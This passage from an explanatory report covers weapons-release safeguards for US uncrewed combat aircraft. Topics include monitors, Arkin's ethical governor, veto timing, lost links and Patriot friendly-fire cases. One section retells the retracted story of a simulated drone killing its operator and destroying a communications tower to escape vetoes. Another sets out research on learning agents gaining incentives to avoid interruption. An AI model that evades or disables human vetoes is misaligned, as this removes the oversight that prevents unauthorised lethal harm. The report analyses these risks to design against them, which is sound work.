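The monitor therefore has to look ahead. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that break no rule yet from states that are actually safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it will. If the authorisation limits where the missile may hit, a target near the edge of the permitted area poses the same problem, because it could leave before the missile arrives. Let *d* be the target's distance from the edge, *v* the fastest it could fly towards the edge and *t* the missile's flight time. The target is inside the area whenever *d* > 0, but the monitor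 should allow the shot only if *d* > *vt*. For a jet at 900 km/h and a flight time of one minute, *d* must be more than 15 km.

Designers also have to decide what happens after the monitor has blocked a shot. An "unlatched" monitor gives control back as soon as the problem clears, whereas a "latched" one waits for a separate condition, such as a human decision. Latching seems clearly better for weapons. If a target crossed the border, turned round and came back, an unlatched monitor would let the CCA fire as soon as the target re-entered the area. A latched monitor would make the software go back to the operator, who might want to know why the target left.

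Auto GCAS doesn't activate if a subsystem it depends on fails, because a false manoeuvre could itself kill the pilot. Copying this behaviour in a release monitor would be dangerous, because a failure would leave the mission software free to fire. The monitor should instead block the shot if it fails or if a "heartbeat", the regular signal that shows a component is still running, is missing.

A monitor that blocks too much is also a risk. During Auto GCAS development, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. CCA operators whose monitor kept rejecting good shots might press for a way to disable it. Hobbs and colleagues add that a monitor brings more cost, more parts that can fail and more ways for an attacker to get in. They advise against using one where a simple controller would be enough.

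### Proving that no route leads to an unauthorised shot

Hobbs and colleagues put the obvious worry as "who checks the checker?" One answer is to keep the monitor simple enough to prove things about it. Formal verification means using mathematics to show that a design meets a precise requirement in every case the model covers. For the illustrative table, the requirement could be:

*Always: if the state is "releasing", then the permission is in date, the operator has consented to this shot and the target is the approved one.*

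A program called a model checker can test this exhaustively. The six states and four yes-or-no facts (whether the permission is in date, the operator has consented, the target matches and the link works) give 6 × 2⁴ = 96 combinations. The model checker starts at "safe" and follows every permitted change from every combination it can reach. If a sequence of changes breaks the requirement, the program prints that sequence.

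The late consent at 14:03:01 shows why this is useful. Testers could run thousands of simulated shots without a message arriving in that gap and a new authorisation following it. The model checker tries the events in every order, so it would find the fault, but only if whoever built the model had thought to include stored messages. It could not find the fault in the 96-combination version, which records whether a consent is present but not which authorisation it belongs to.

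Real release logic also deals with time, position and many more messages, so the number of combinations grows quickly. Engineers can divide the problem and prove each part separately. A clock might guarantee an error of less than a tenth of a second as long as it has power. The state logic might then guarantee that no missile leaves after expiry, assuming the clock is that accurate. Hobbs and colleagues call this assume-guarantee reasoning and cite its use, with related methods, on monitors for spacecraft and on the logic that switches an aircraft into automatic manoeuvres. The conclusion for the whole system fails if any assumption is false.

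A proof about a design doesn't cover code that departs from the design, and proofs about the design or the code don't fix a badly written requirement. Hobbs and colleagues quote an opinion that specification is arguably the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous aerospace systems. They also note that neural networks are often too complex for rigorous guarantees. For a CCA, it therefore makes more sense to prove that the gate will block an unauthorised request than to prove that the mission software will never make one.

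### The ethical governor

The "ethical governor" is one of the best-documented early designs for such a gate. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues built it at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2009 with US Army funding. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within set limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out.

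The governor works from a list of rules, each written as a logical statement. Prohibitions come from the laws of war or the mission's rules of engagement, and obligations come from the rules of engagement. The laws of war are in long-term storage, which takes a special two-key permission to change, while the rules for a particular mission are in short-term storage. Every time the controller proposes an attack, the governor recomputes the facts and goes through the rules again:

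1. Someone must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there must be a military need.
2. The system must have identified the target with enough certainty, using a threshold set before the mission.
3. No active prohibition may apply.
4. At least one obligation must apply.
5. Some choice of weapon and release point must keep the expected harm to civilians and buildings within a limit that depends on the target's importance.

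A component called the "lethality permitter" then allows or blocks the attack. If no rule forbids or requires the attack, the aircraft holds fire. This default is sensible and stricter than a list of prohibitions alone.

The designers tested the governor on a simulated uncrewed aircraft armed with missiles and bombs. By default, the aircraft's controller attacked any enemy it recognised inside either of two "kill zones". In one scenario, enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The controller proposed an attack, but the governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark and suppressed the attack.

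In the other scenario, an enemy convoy stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. No prohibition applied to the convoy itself, and one rule required the aircraft to attack convoys. The governor rejected release points where the bomb would damage the hospital or the flats, and selected one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The convoy's importance as a target was two on a scale of five, and a table of invented values allowed a low level of harm for a target of that importance.

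In both runs, the logic worked as its designers intended. The runs are weak evidence about real attacks because the simulation supplied the identifications, the weapon effects were hypothetical, and the designers explicitly assumed that future sensors would be good enough. US policy would class this aircraft as an autonomous weapon system, however strict the governor was, because software chose the targets inside the kill zones.

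The override is the most questionable part. Each rule has a marker that makes it active or inactive, and the designers also meant this marker to record operator overrides. An operator who makes a prohibition inactive can let through an attack that the governor would have stopped. The release logic for a CCA could instead allow only overrides that prevent a shot. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) discusses the consequences of overrides, along with a prototype "responsibility advisor" for use before a mission. Arkin also wanted a check after the event, and told the science writer Paul Hyman that a message would go to military lawyers for review, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks.

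It's unclear whether the design influenced any real weapon. When Hyman asked about the Pentagon's plans for it, Arkin said that researchers hand in a project and "get little or no feedback".

### The label that a monitor can't check

A monitor can check a time against a clock and a position against a map, but it has no similar reference for checking whether a "hostile" track is hostile. If a pilot authorises an attack on an airliner that the display shows as a bomber, the track number matches, the permission has not expired and every check passes. The formal proof also holds, because the requirement mentions only the approved target.

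ASTM's standard separates "assured" data, which is backed by enough evidence, from "unassured" data, which the trusted parts may not use directly. A "hostile" label from a machine-learning program would normally be unassured, so the input manager would have to validate it before the trusted parts could use it, for instance by checking whether independent measurements are consistent. This check could catch two tracks that swap labels, because the aircraft under each label would seem to jump sideways faster than any jet can fly. It wouldn't catch an airliner that was mislabelled from the start and flew steadily.

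The usual solution is to have a person identify the target and the monitor enforce that person's choice. This fits US policy for semi-autonomous weapons and keeps the monitor simple, but the person may be looking at the same wrong display. In one of the Department of Defense's examples, the person controlling the system mistakenly asks to fire on friendly forces, and the commander recognises them and refuses. A second check like this helps only if the person making it has different information.

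Arkin replies that robots may eventually distinguish legitimate targets from others better than humans can in the confusion of battle. That may well prove true for some sensors and targets. But the monitor couldn't use that general advantage to check whether a particular label was right, and the certainty score in his governor came from the same perception system as the label. The precepts guide suggests setting limits on when to trust a learned model and passing anything outside them to a human. It also warns that such models can fail when the data shift unnoticed, which is when the score is least reliable.

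A more promising approach is to have the monitor look for reasons not to fire. It can block the shot if the target sends a valid friendly reply or a civilian transponder code, or is following a published airline route, even though it can't establish that a target is hostile. These checks are simple and could use a receiver that the mission software doesn't control. An enemy could exploit them by imitating an airliner, so a commander might want some of them to refer the decision to a person instead of blocking the shot. The checks would also miss an airliner that was off its route with a broken transponder.

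### What the government architecture settles

Where a CCA's monitor should go depends partly on the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), the government-owned architecture that makes mission autonomy programs interchangeable. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026) reports that by February engineers had used A-GRA to install Collins Aerospace's program on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's Hivemind on the YFQ-44A. Collins's program had flown by then, while Hivemind was still in system-level testing.

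Those installations are good evidence that A-GRA can connect different programs to different aircraft, but they don't show how the release logic works. In the statements that The Aviationist reports, the Air Force and the companies talk about speed, competition and freedom from a single supplier, but not about whether a mission program can command a launch or only request one.

The connection between the mission program and the aircraft is the natural place for a gate. If the aircraft's side stores the authorisation, tracks the time and controls the release consent signal, the Air Force can replace Collins's program with Shield AI's and keep the same gate. If the mission program does these jobs, the gate changes with every supplier. Shield AI says that Hivemind can route the YFQ-44A around no-fly zones, so at least one kind of limit seems to be inside the mission software. That is fine for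 navigation, but the mission software shouldn't be the only thing that keeps a missile within its permitted area.

The Air Force has good reasons to keep some details secret. An enemy who knew which events cancel a permission would try to cause them. But the Air Force could confirm that a separate gate exists, and that mission software can't open it, without revealing those events.

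## How much time does a person have to stop a shot?

A gate on the aircraft can hold each missile until a person consents, or release it unless a person objects. In the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing*, the Air Force promised in February 2026 that a human "retains authority over weapons release decisions" throughout CCA testing. Either kind of gate could fit that promise. But a person who can only object has to do so in time, so a promise of an "immediate veto" means little unless it specifies how much time the person has.

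### A budget in seconds

Suppose a CCA sends its operator a firing request and will release the missile *W* seconds later unless it receives a veto. The veto works only if

*W* > *d*₁ + *n* + *j* + *d*₂ + *a*

Here *d*₁ is the link delay from the aircraft to the operator's display, *n* is the time the operator takes to notice the request, *j* is the time the operator takes to judge it, *d*₂ is the link delay from the operator back to the aircraft, and *a* is the time the aircraft needs to stop the release after the veto arrives.

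In an invented example, the window is 10 seconds, the link takes 0.5 seconds each way and the aircraft needs 0.3 seconds to abort. That leaves the operator 8.7 seconds to notice and judge a request, which is more than enough for one request if the operator needs 4 seconds. If three CCA send requests at the same moment and the operator handles them in order, at 4 seconds each, the third decision comes after 12 seconds, too late to stop that shot.

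| Request | Answer reaches the aircraft after | Answer is "no", under a veto rule | Answer is "yes", under a consent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 s | Shot stopped | Missile fired |
| 2 | 9 s | Shot stopped | Missile fired |
| 3 | 13 s | Too late: the missile left at 10 s | Too late: the request lapsed at 10 s |

The operator's third answer is equally late under both rules. Under the veto rule, the CCA has fired a missile at a target the operator meant to refuse, while under the consent rule it has missed a shot the operator wanted.

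The operator has little time to spare on the second request either. If the operator spends one second looking out of the cockpit before starting, the second veto takes effect after 10.3 seconds and that missile launches too. The budget covers only whether a veto can arrive in time, not how well people use the time.

A longer window helps up to a point. Three simultaneous requests need a window of 13.3 seconds, and eight need 33.3 seconds. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, notes proposed ratios of three to eight CCA per crewed fighter, though the Air Force's current plan is unclear. In 33 seconds a jet at 900 km/h flies more than 8 km, so the situation in which the software asked to fire may no longer exist when it fires.

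Two simple changes would help more. The software could wait to start a second countdown until the operator has answered the first request. The operator could also have a single control that stops every pending shot, though it would also stop shots that should go ahead.

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in Air Force acquisition, would rather make each judgment easier. He told a conference in December 2026 that operators already face an overwhelming mental load and that lethal decisions need to become "largely intuitive" for the person making them, Trevithick reports. A better display could well cut the 4 seconds, but it could also just make people press the button sooner.

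### What the link takes and what the person takes

Published link delays range from about a quarter of a second to two seconds each way. A NASA-led study, *Effects of Unmanned Aircraft Voice Communication Delay on En Route Air Traffic* (Hayashi, Keeler and colleagues, 2022), reports that RTCA, a US aviation standards body, considered 0.226 seconds achievable over ground stations and 0.72 seconds over a geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (Thirtyacre, 2022) gives a typical range of 0.25 to 1 second for military drones flown from beyond the horizon.

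The table puts these figures into the invented 10-second window, still with 0.3 seconds to abort and 4 seconds per request.

| Link | Delay each way | Time left for the operator | Simultaneous requests answered in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground stations, RTCA estimate | 0.226 s | 9.2 s | 2 |
| Geostationary satellite, RTCA estimate | 0.72 s | 8.3 s | 2 |
| Military drone, slow end of the range | 1 s | 7.7 s | 1 |
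| Long satellite route, voice delay in NASA's test | 2 s | 5.7 s | 1 |

Replacing the slowest of these links with the fastest saves about 3.5 seconds on the round trip, but one extra request adds a delay of 4 seconds. The number of aircraft per operator can therefore matter more than the quality of the link.

None of these figures was measured on a CCA's link. A link from a fighter 50 km away should have little delay, because a radio signal covers that distance in less than a fifth of a millisecond and nearly all the delay comes from equipment. A signal takes about 0.24 seconds to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down. Satellites in low orbit cut that travel time to a few thousandths of a second. In December 2022, General Atomics and the Air National Guard flew an MQ-9A with a control link through low-orbit satellites, according to General Atomics' *Capability Provides Global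 Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* (2023).

Old equipment on the ground can cancel such gains. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that replacing a copper-wired terminal with a fibre-optic one at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico cut the lag between a drone pilot's input and the aircraft's response by as much as four seconds. A lag of that size would use up nearly half of the 8.7 seconds. Whoever sets the window has to measure the lag over the whole route, including the slowest terminal.

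People also tend to misjudge delay. Hayashi and colleagues describe a 1960s experiment in which researchers at Bell Telephone Laboratories inserted delays into office phone lines. Most callers didn't notice, and those who sensed something was wrong tended to blame the other person for being slow or inattentive. A CCA's display should therefore show the age of its data and the time left to object, so the operator doesn't have to estimate either.

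Thirtyacre had 29 fighter pilots fly 348 simulated dogfights with different delays between their controls and the aircraft. He scored their position from −1, directly in front of the enemy, to +1, directly behind. A round-trip delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the score by about 0.4 in high-speed fights, enough to turn an even fight into one the pilot would probably lose. This supports letting software fly the CCA and choose the moment of launch. Delay should affect a veto less, because a veto is a single message that doesn't need constant correction. But Thirtyacre also concluded that link delay acts like slow human thinking and adds to it, and this applies to a veto too.

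Hayashi and colleagues cite an average of 3.3 seconds between the end of an air traffic controller's instruction to turn and the start of the pilot's reply. Deciding whether a track on a screen is really an enemy fighter is harder than understanding a routine order, so 4 seconds per request is probably optimistic.

Remote pilots in civil aviation have more time. In NASA's simulation, software first alerted them up to 60 seconds before their aircraft would come too close to another, then gave a more urgent alert at 30 seconds. With a two-second voice delay, more of the first alerts became urgent ones. The same delay increased controllers' workload only when traffic was heavy. This suggests that testing a veto with a single request, when the operator has little else to do, will make a slow link look better than it is.

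The time allowed for stopping a shot also has to be long enough for a slow judgment over a slow link, not just for the average case. If a person typically takes 4 seconds to judge a target, a good share of judgments will take longer, and those are likely to involve the doubtful targets.

### When a shot can no longer be stopped

The abort time *a* depends on where the point of no return lies. It comes before the missile leaves, because the launch sequence includes steps that the aircraft can't reverse, such as starting the missile's internal battery. An abort just after that step might still keep the missile on the aircraft, but the missile would probably be unusable until ground crews had serviced it. Once the rocket motor is burning, the launch can't be reversed.

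A designer should measure *a* from the last moment a stop command still works until launch. If the final second of the sequence can't be interrupted, *a* is at least 1 second instead of 0.3, and the operator in the example has at most 8.0 seconds instead of 8.7. Two requests that take 4 seconds each would then leave no margin.

With some weapons, a person can still prevent the hit after launch. It depends mostly on whether the weapon still needs anything from the operator:

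- **Laser- or wire-guided weapons that the operator steers.** The operator can direct them away from the target for most of the flight. The Department of Defense counts these as manually guided and leaves them out of Directive 3000.09.
- **Weapons with a command link.** Some will accept a new target or an order to break off. The US Navy can redirect later versions of the Tomahawk cruise missile in flight, and the operator of a small Switchblade attack drone can call off its dive.
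- **"Fire and forget" missiles.** These home in by themselves. Even cutting off an AIM-120's updates before its own radar takes over doesn't reliably make it miss.

Diversion moves the deadline from launch to shortly before impact, which can give a person many more seconds to stop a shot. The link delay still applies. If it is 0.72 seconds each way, a drone's sensor operator sees the target as it was 0.72 seconds ago, and an order to move the laser takes another 0.72 seconds to arrive. The operator therefore can't respond in time to anything that happens at the target in the last 1.4 seconds before impact, and the weapon also needs time to turn. A diverted weapon still has to land somewhere, so the crew should pick an empty spot before they fire.

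With the AIM-120s that the first CCA carry, the operator's budget ends before launch.

### "Abort" in close air support

Controllers have long been able to stop a crewed aircraft's attack with a spoken order. In close air support, where aircraft attack targets near friendly troops, the controller directing the attack is usually on the ground with those troops. The crew normally waits to hear "cleared hot" before releasing a weapon. If the controller then sees the aircraft lining up on the wrong building, or friendly soldiers moving towards the target, the controller calls "abort" and the crew breaks off.

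The controller must consent to an attack and can still veto it afterwards. If the radio fails before the controller says "cleared hot", the crew flies over the target without attacking. If it fails afterwards, the crew can't hear "abort" and may drop the bomb, so the consent rule protects people from a radio failure only until the controller consents.

US forces have three types of control for these attacks. Under types 1 and 2, the controller clears each attack separately. Under type 3, the controller can clear several attacks in advance within set limits, while keeping the power to abort. Type 3 closely resembles the box authorisation, except that trained people in the cockpit look at each target and can refuse it. The close air support scenario from CSIS uses all three. If the controllers in it also direct CCA, the release logic would have to execute an "abort" command in any state before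 launch, and the controller would need to know how long the command takes to work.

### When the link fails

If the link is lost, a consent rule prevents the shot, but a veto rule allows it to go ahead. Links can also fail in only one direction. If messages from the aircraft stop arriving, the operator doesn't learn that a countdown has begun. If messages to the aircraft stop arriving, the operator can see the countdown, but the veto doesn't reach the aircraft.

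Directive 3000.09 requires a system that cannot stay within the commander's and operator's intentions to end the engagement or seek the operator's input. The directive doesn't explicitly cover a lost link, but an aircraft that has lost its link cannot reach the operator, so it must end the engagement if it cannot stay within those intentions. A CCA that still can may continue, for example with an approved attack on one track.

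The rule is much harder to meet with a bare veto. The Directive's definition of "failure" includes jamming and degraded communications, and an operator-supervised system has to let operators end an engagement even "in the event of a weapon system failure". Together, these definitions suggest that a veto that stops working when the link is lost doesn't count as supervision.

One remedy is to let the countdown run only while the aircraft receives a regular signal from the operator's station. If the aircraft misses two signals in a row, it cancels the shot. With a signal every half second, that takes about a second, so the aircraft may still fire if the link fails in the last second of the countdown. The signal also shows only that the station is on, so the shot goes ahead even if the operator is looking away or unconscious.

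The military argument against requiring fresh consent for every shot is that an enemy can jam the link. A CCA may have a good shot for only a few seconds. If the link is jammed during those seconds, it can't get consent to fire, and the crewed fighters that were counting on its missiles have to face the enemy alone. The harm is greater when a larger share of an air force's missiles is on uncrewed aircraft. The Department of Defense takes this argument seriously, adding that minimising failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

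Jamming is a sound reason to let pilots consent earlier, for instance to an attack on one named track. People sometimes use it to argue for more than that, but it isn't by itself a reason to let software choose targets.

The operator's location also matters, because a fighter near the CCA can use a short, direct link, which is generally harder to jam than a satellite link. CSIS also wants fast links for the missions it would have pilots control from the cockpit, where losing a second would do the most harm.

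There are practical as well as moral reasons to keep the connection. Schwencke (2026), in the opinion piece *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, makes the general claim that the preference for a human on the loop is "more than a normative one". One practical reason is that an enemy who can jam the link can often also send false signals or use decoys, so the aircraft may lose its operator just when its own picture of the sky is least trustworthy.

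A supporter of more autonomy can answer that some attacks leave no time for any of this. If missiles are already flying towards a crewed aircraft, nobody could have consented early to named tracks that didn't exist a few seconds ago. US policy partly reflects this argument. It exempts operator-supervised weapons from the usual senior review when they defend crewed aircraft and bases against sudden or massed attacks, but only if they select objects, such as incoming missiles, and not people. This exemption is much narrower than a general permission to hunt for targets when the link is lost.

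### The drone that attacked its operator

So far the veto has failed because it came too late or was lost. People also worry that software might learn to remove the veto. The best-known example is a story that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI Test and Operations, told at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023.

The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reproduces the society's account of Hamilton's talk. Hamilton described a simulated test in which an AI-enabled drone earned points for each surface-to-air missile site it destroyed, while a human gave the final go or no-go. He said the drone killed the operator because the operator sometimes told it not to attack. The trainers then taught it that killing the operator would lose it points, and it instead destroyed the communication tower that the operator used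 to send the no-go.

None of this happened, even in simulation. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The society added his correction to its website on 2 June 2023, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. An Air Force spokesperson denied that it had run any such simulation. Hamilton still said that the outcome was plausible and that the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to realise this.

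The story is worthless as evidence about real drones but more useful as a thought experiment, mainly because it depends on two bad design choices. First, the drone earned points for destroying a site even when the operator had refused the attack. Second, it could fire when it received no message from the operator, which is the only reason destroying the tower helped. If every shot required the operator's consent, the drone couldn't fire after killing the operator, so it couldn't earn any more points.

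The War Zone asked why the designers would deduct points for attacks on friendly forces when they could block them entirely. A separate gate would have blocked the shots at the operator and the tower, whatever the software had learned, because nobody had authorised them.

### Could software learn to avoid a veto?

Software that a gate prevents from firing without permission can still learn to make vetoes less likely if vetoes reduce its reward. It could learn to send requests when the operator is busy, or to fly approaches to which the operator has rarely objected.

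In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. These interruptions give the robot more incentive to stay inside, which nobody intended.

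They also give a simple numerical example. An agent can get a reward of 0.9 at every step by staying in a state where nobody interrupts it, or 1 at every step by passing through a state where someone may. Each later reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, the higher-reward route is worth 2 in total and the other 1.8. If a person interrupts at least half the time, the higher-reward route is worth no more than 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account will then always choose the 0.9 route, and nobody will interrupt it again.

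Whether an agent ends up like this depends on how it learns. Two classic methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate of how good each action is in each state, and both update it in this form:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × *V*)

Here α sets how fast the agent learns, γ sets how much the future counts, and *V* is the estimated value of the next step. Q-learning sets *V* to the value of the best action available next, whatever the agent does, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes. If an operator forces the agent to hold fire, Sarsa uses the value of holding fire, so its estimate for the approach that led to the veto starts to fall. Q-learning still uses the value of the best action, so the veto doesn't change its estimate.

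Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is "safely interruptible", meaning that however often people interrupt it, it ends up choosing the actions that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Sarsa isn't, but a small change makes it so, which is taking *V* from the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

The proof rests on assumptions that fit a combat aircraft badly:

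- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other. An aircraft can't get back from having shot down an airliner.
- The agent goes on trying every action in every state without end.
- The reward is correct, so the proof doesn't cover Hamilton's drone, which earned points for attacks that its operator had refused.
- The agent must sometimes ignore the stop button, so that interruptions don't prevent it from exploring. The chance that it obeys rises towards 1, but slowly. On one schedule that satisfies the proof, it is 1 − 1/ln *t* at step *t*, so after a million steps the agent still ignores about 7% of interruptions.

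Ignoring 7% of vetoes is unacceptable with a real missile, though harmless in a simulator. The easiest solution is to train the software, then stop it learning before people are allowed to interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong note that this would work for a fixed task. A CCA whose mission software doesn't change in flight can't learn from a veto during that flight, but its developers still have to be careful with simulated vetoes in training and with retraining on data from real missions.

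The result also doesn't cover many newer methods. Orseau and Armstrong didn't know whether policy-search methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, could easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, lists Sarsa and policy gradient, a common policy-search method, as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification can sometimes make them so.

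Groups of learning agents are even harder to interrupt safely, and CCA will fly in groups. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often brakes by hand, which slows both cars down. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a crash, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Adam's brake still works, but he is now afraid to use it, even in snow.

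Giving each car a learning method that is safe for a single agent doesn't solve this, because each car also learns from what happens to the other. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that agents that see only their own actions can be made safe if they can detect interruptions and exclude the affected experience from their learning. For CCA, that would mean marking every veto in the training data of every aircraft in the group, including those that nobody vetoed.

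Safe interruptibility has a drawback even where it works, because an agent that learns nothing from vetoes will keep proposing the shots that people refuse. Developers will want the software to learn which kinds of target are wrong without learning that certain kinds of operator reduce its reward. The safest way is probably to have people review the refused shots between flights and correct the reward themselves.

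## Do human supervisors stop wrong shots?

An operator with a good link, enough time and a working stop button still has to realise that the shot is wrong. The best evidence on whether operators do comes from air defence, where crews on land and at sea have supervised highly automated missile systems since the 1980s. This evidence overrepresents failures, because investigators report at length on the wrong shots that crews allowed but seldom hear about those they stopped.

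### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The US Army's Patriot missile system needs an operator's consent to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes the shot. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces the logic of the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* to Safeguard, a 1970s system built to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. He recalls that the Army first told crews not to use automatic mode, because the software coped badly with ambiguous tracks in crowded lower airspace. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to direct each step, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, and the Army came out of the war confident in that mode.

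In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, though it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units made 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly jets.

The first jet was a Royal Air Force Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time on 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared, indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The computer's criteria for that label were broad enough to cover such missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent fit the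 criteria. The Tornado did not reply to an electronic friend-or-foe query. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen.

Two checks had failed without anyone noticing. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit didn't show. The battery could send encrypted queries but hadn't loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted ones that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The RAF's board of inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the battery's crew recognise the Tornado as friendly.

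The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than 10 seconds, possibly because they are counting from different events. Either way, waiting would have helped, because the board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

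The ministry describes the crew as launching the missile, so a person seems to have consented to this shot. That consent added very little, because the crew had almost no information beyond the computer's label and the lack of a transponder signal. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the American side of the war, blamed the transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British board also blamed the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the training.

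A day later, on 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired first and disabled the battery with a radar-homing missile, but nobody was hurt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a weaker source, adds that the Patriot crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic. If that is right, nobody was at the console to veto a shot. The pilot also made a mistake, taking the battery for an enemy one.

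Lambeth's history of the air war, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, describes other aircrews making frantic calls to radar aircraft to get a Patriot to break its lock. Some of those calls may have prevented a shot. They would then count as successful human interventions, but by the people in the targeted aircraft.

### An order that did two jobs

The third incident is the most useful for designing release logic because it followed an attempt to put people back in control. After the Tornado loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they in effect added a consent step to a veto system. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

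On 2 April, a battery near Karbala reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the command centre marked it as one. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and judged itself to be the target. Central Command's investigators found that each report made the others look more reliable, according to the summary covered in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). There was no Iraqi missile. According to Hawley, radar interference had created a false track.

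The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and homed in on a Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In the Washington Post's account, the command centre directly ordered the launch of two missiles.

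If Hawley is right, a person released the missile without intending to, yet a log of button presses would make the release look deliberate. Separate steps for arming and authorising would guard against unintended releases on a CCA.

The agreement between the batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains that Patriot radars could produce false tracks when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft. The second battery may therefore have helped cause the error it appeared to confirm.

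An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to end the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this judgment hindsight. White's father said the missiles destroyed the jet less than 10 seconds after his son reported seeing them, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Central Command ultimately said no disciplinary action was warranted.

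The Air Force then took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the specific shot. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but it didn't fire at anything else either. No more ballistic missiles came, and Hawley notes that the approval process would often have been too slow to engage one.

### When almost everything in the sky is friendly

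The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found three main shortfalls. The encrypted friend-or-foe system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence units didn't share a common picture, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating method was "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software. This method suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

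Given these numbers, crews could be right to think the software was very accurate and still be wrong to trust its alerts. The table shows how many alerts would be false if the software labeled all nine real missiles correctly and mislabeled a small share of the friendly sorties.

| Friendly sorties mislabelled as missiles | False alerts in 41,000 sorties | Share of all alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|
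| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

The third row matches the two friendly jets that Patriot shot at. A crew member who had watched thousands of aircraft pass without a false alert would have had good reason to believe the next alert, yet nearly one in five engagements was against a friendly aircraft. There may have been more false alerts, since crews may have correctly dismissed some that the record doesn't include.

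The same arithmetic applies to a CCA flying among friendly fighters. An operator who knows that the software correctly identified 99.99% of friendly aircraft in tests still can't tell how often a "hostile" label is right, because that also depends on how many enemy aircraft are present. Operators need to be most suspicious of the label when enemies are few, which is also when long quiet spells make it hardest to stay alert.

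The board's remedy was more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

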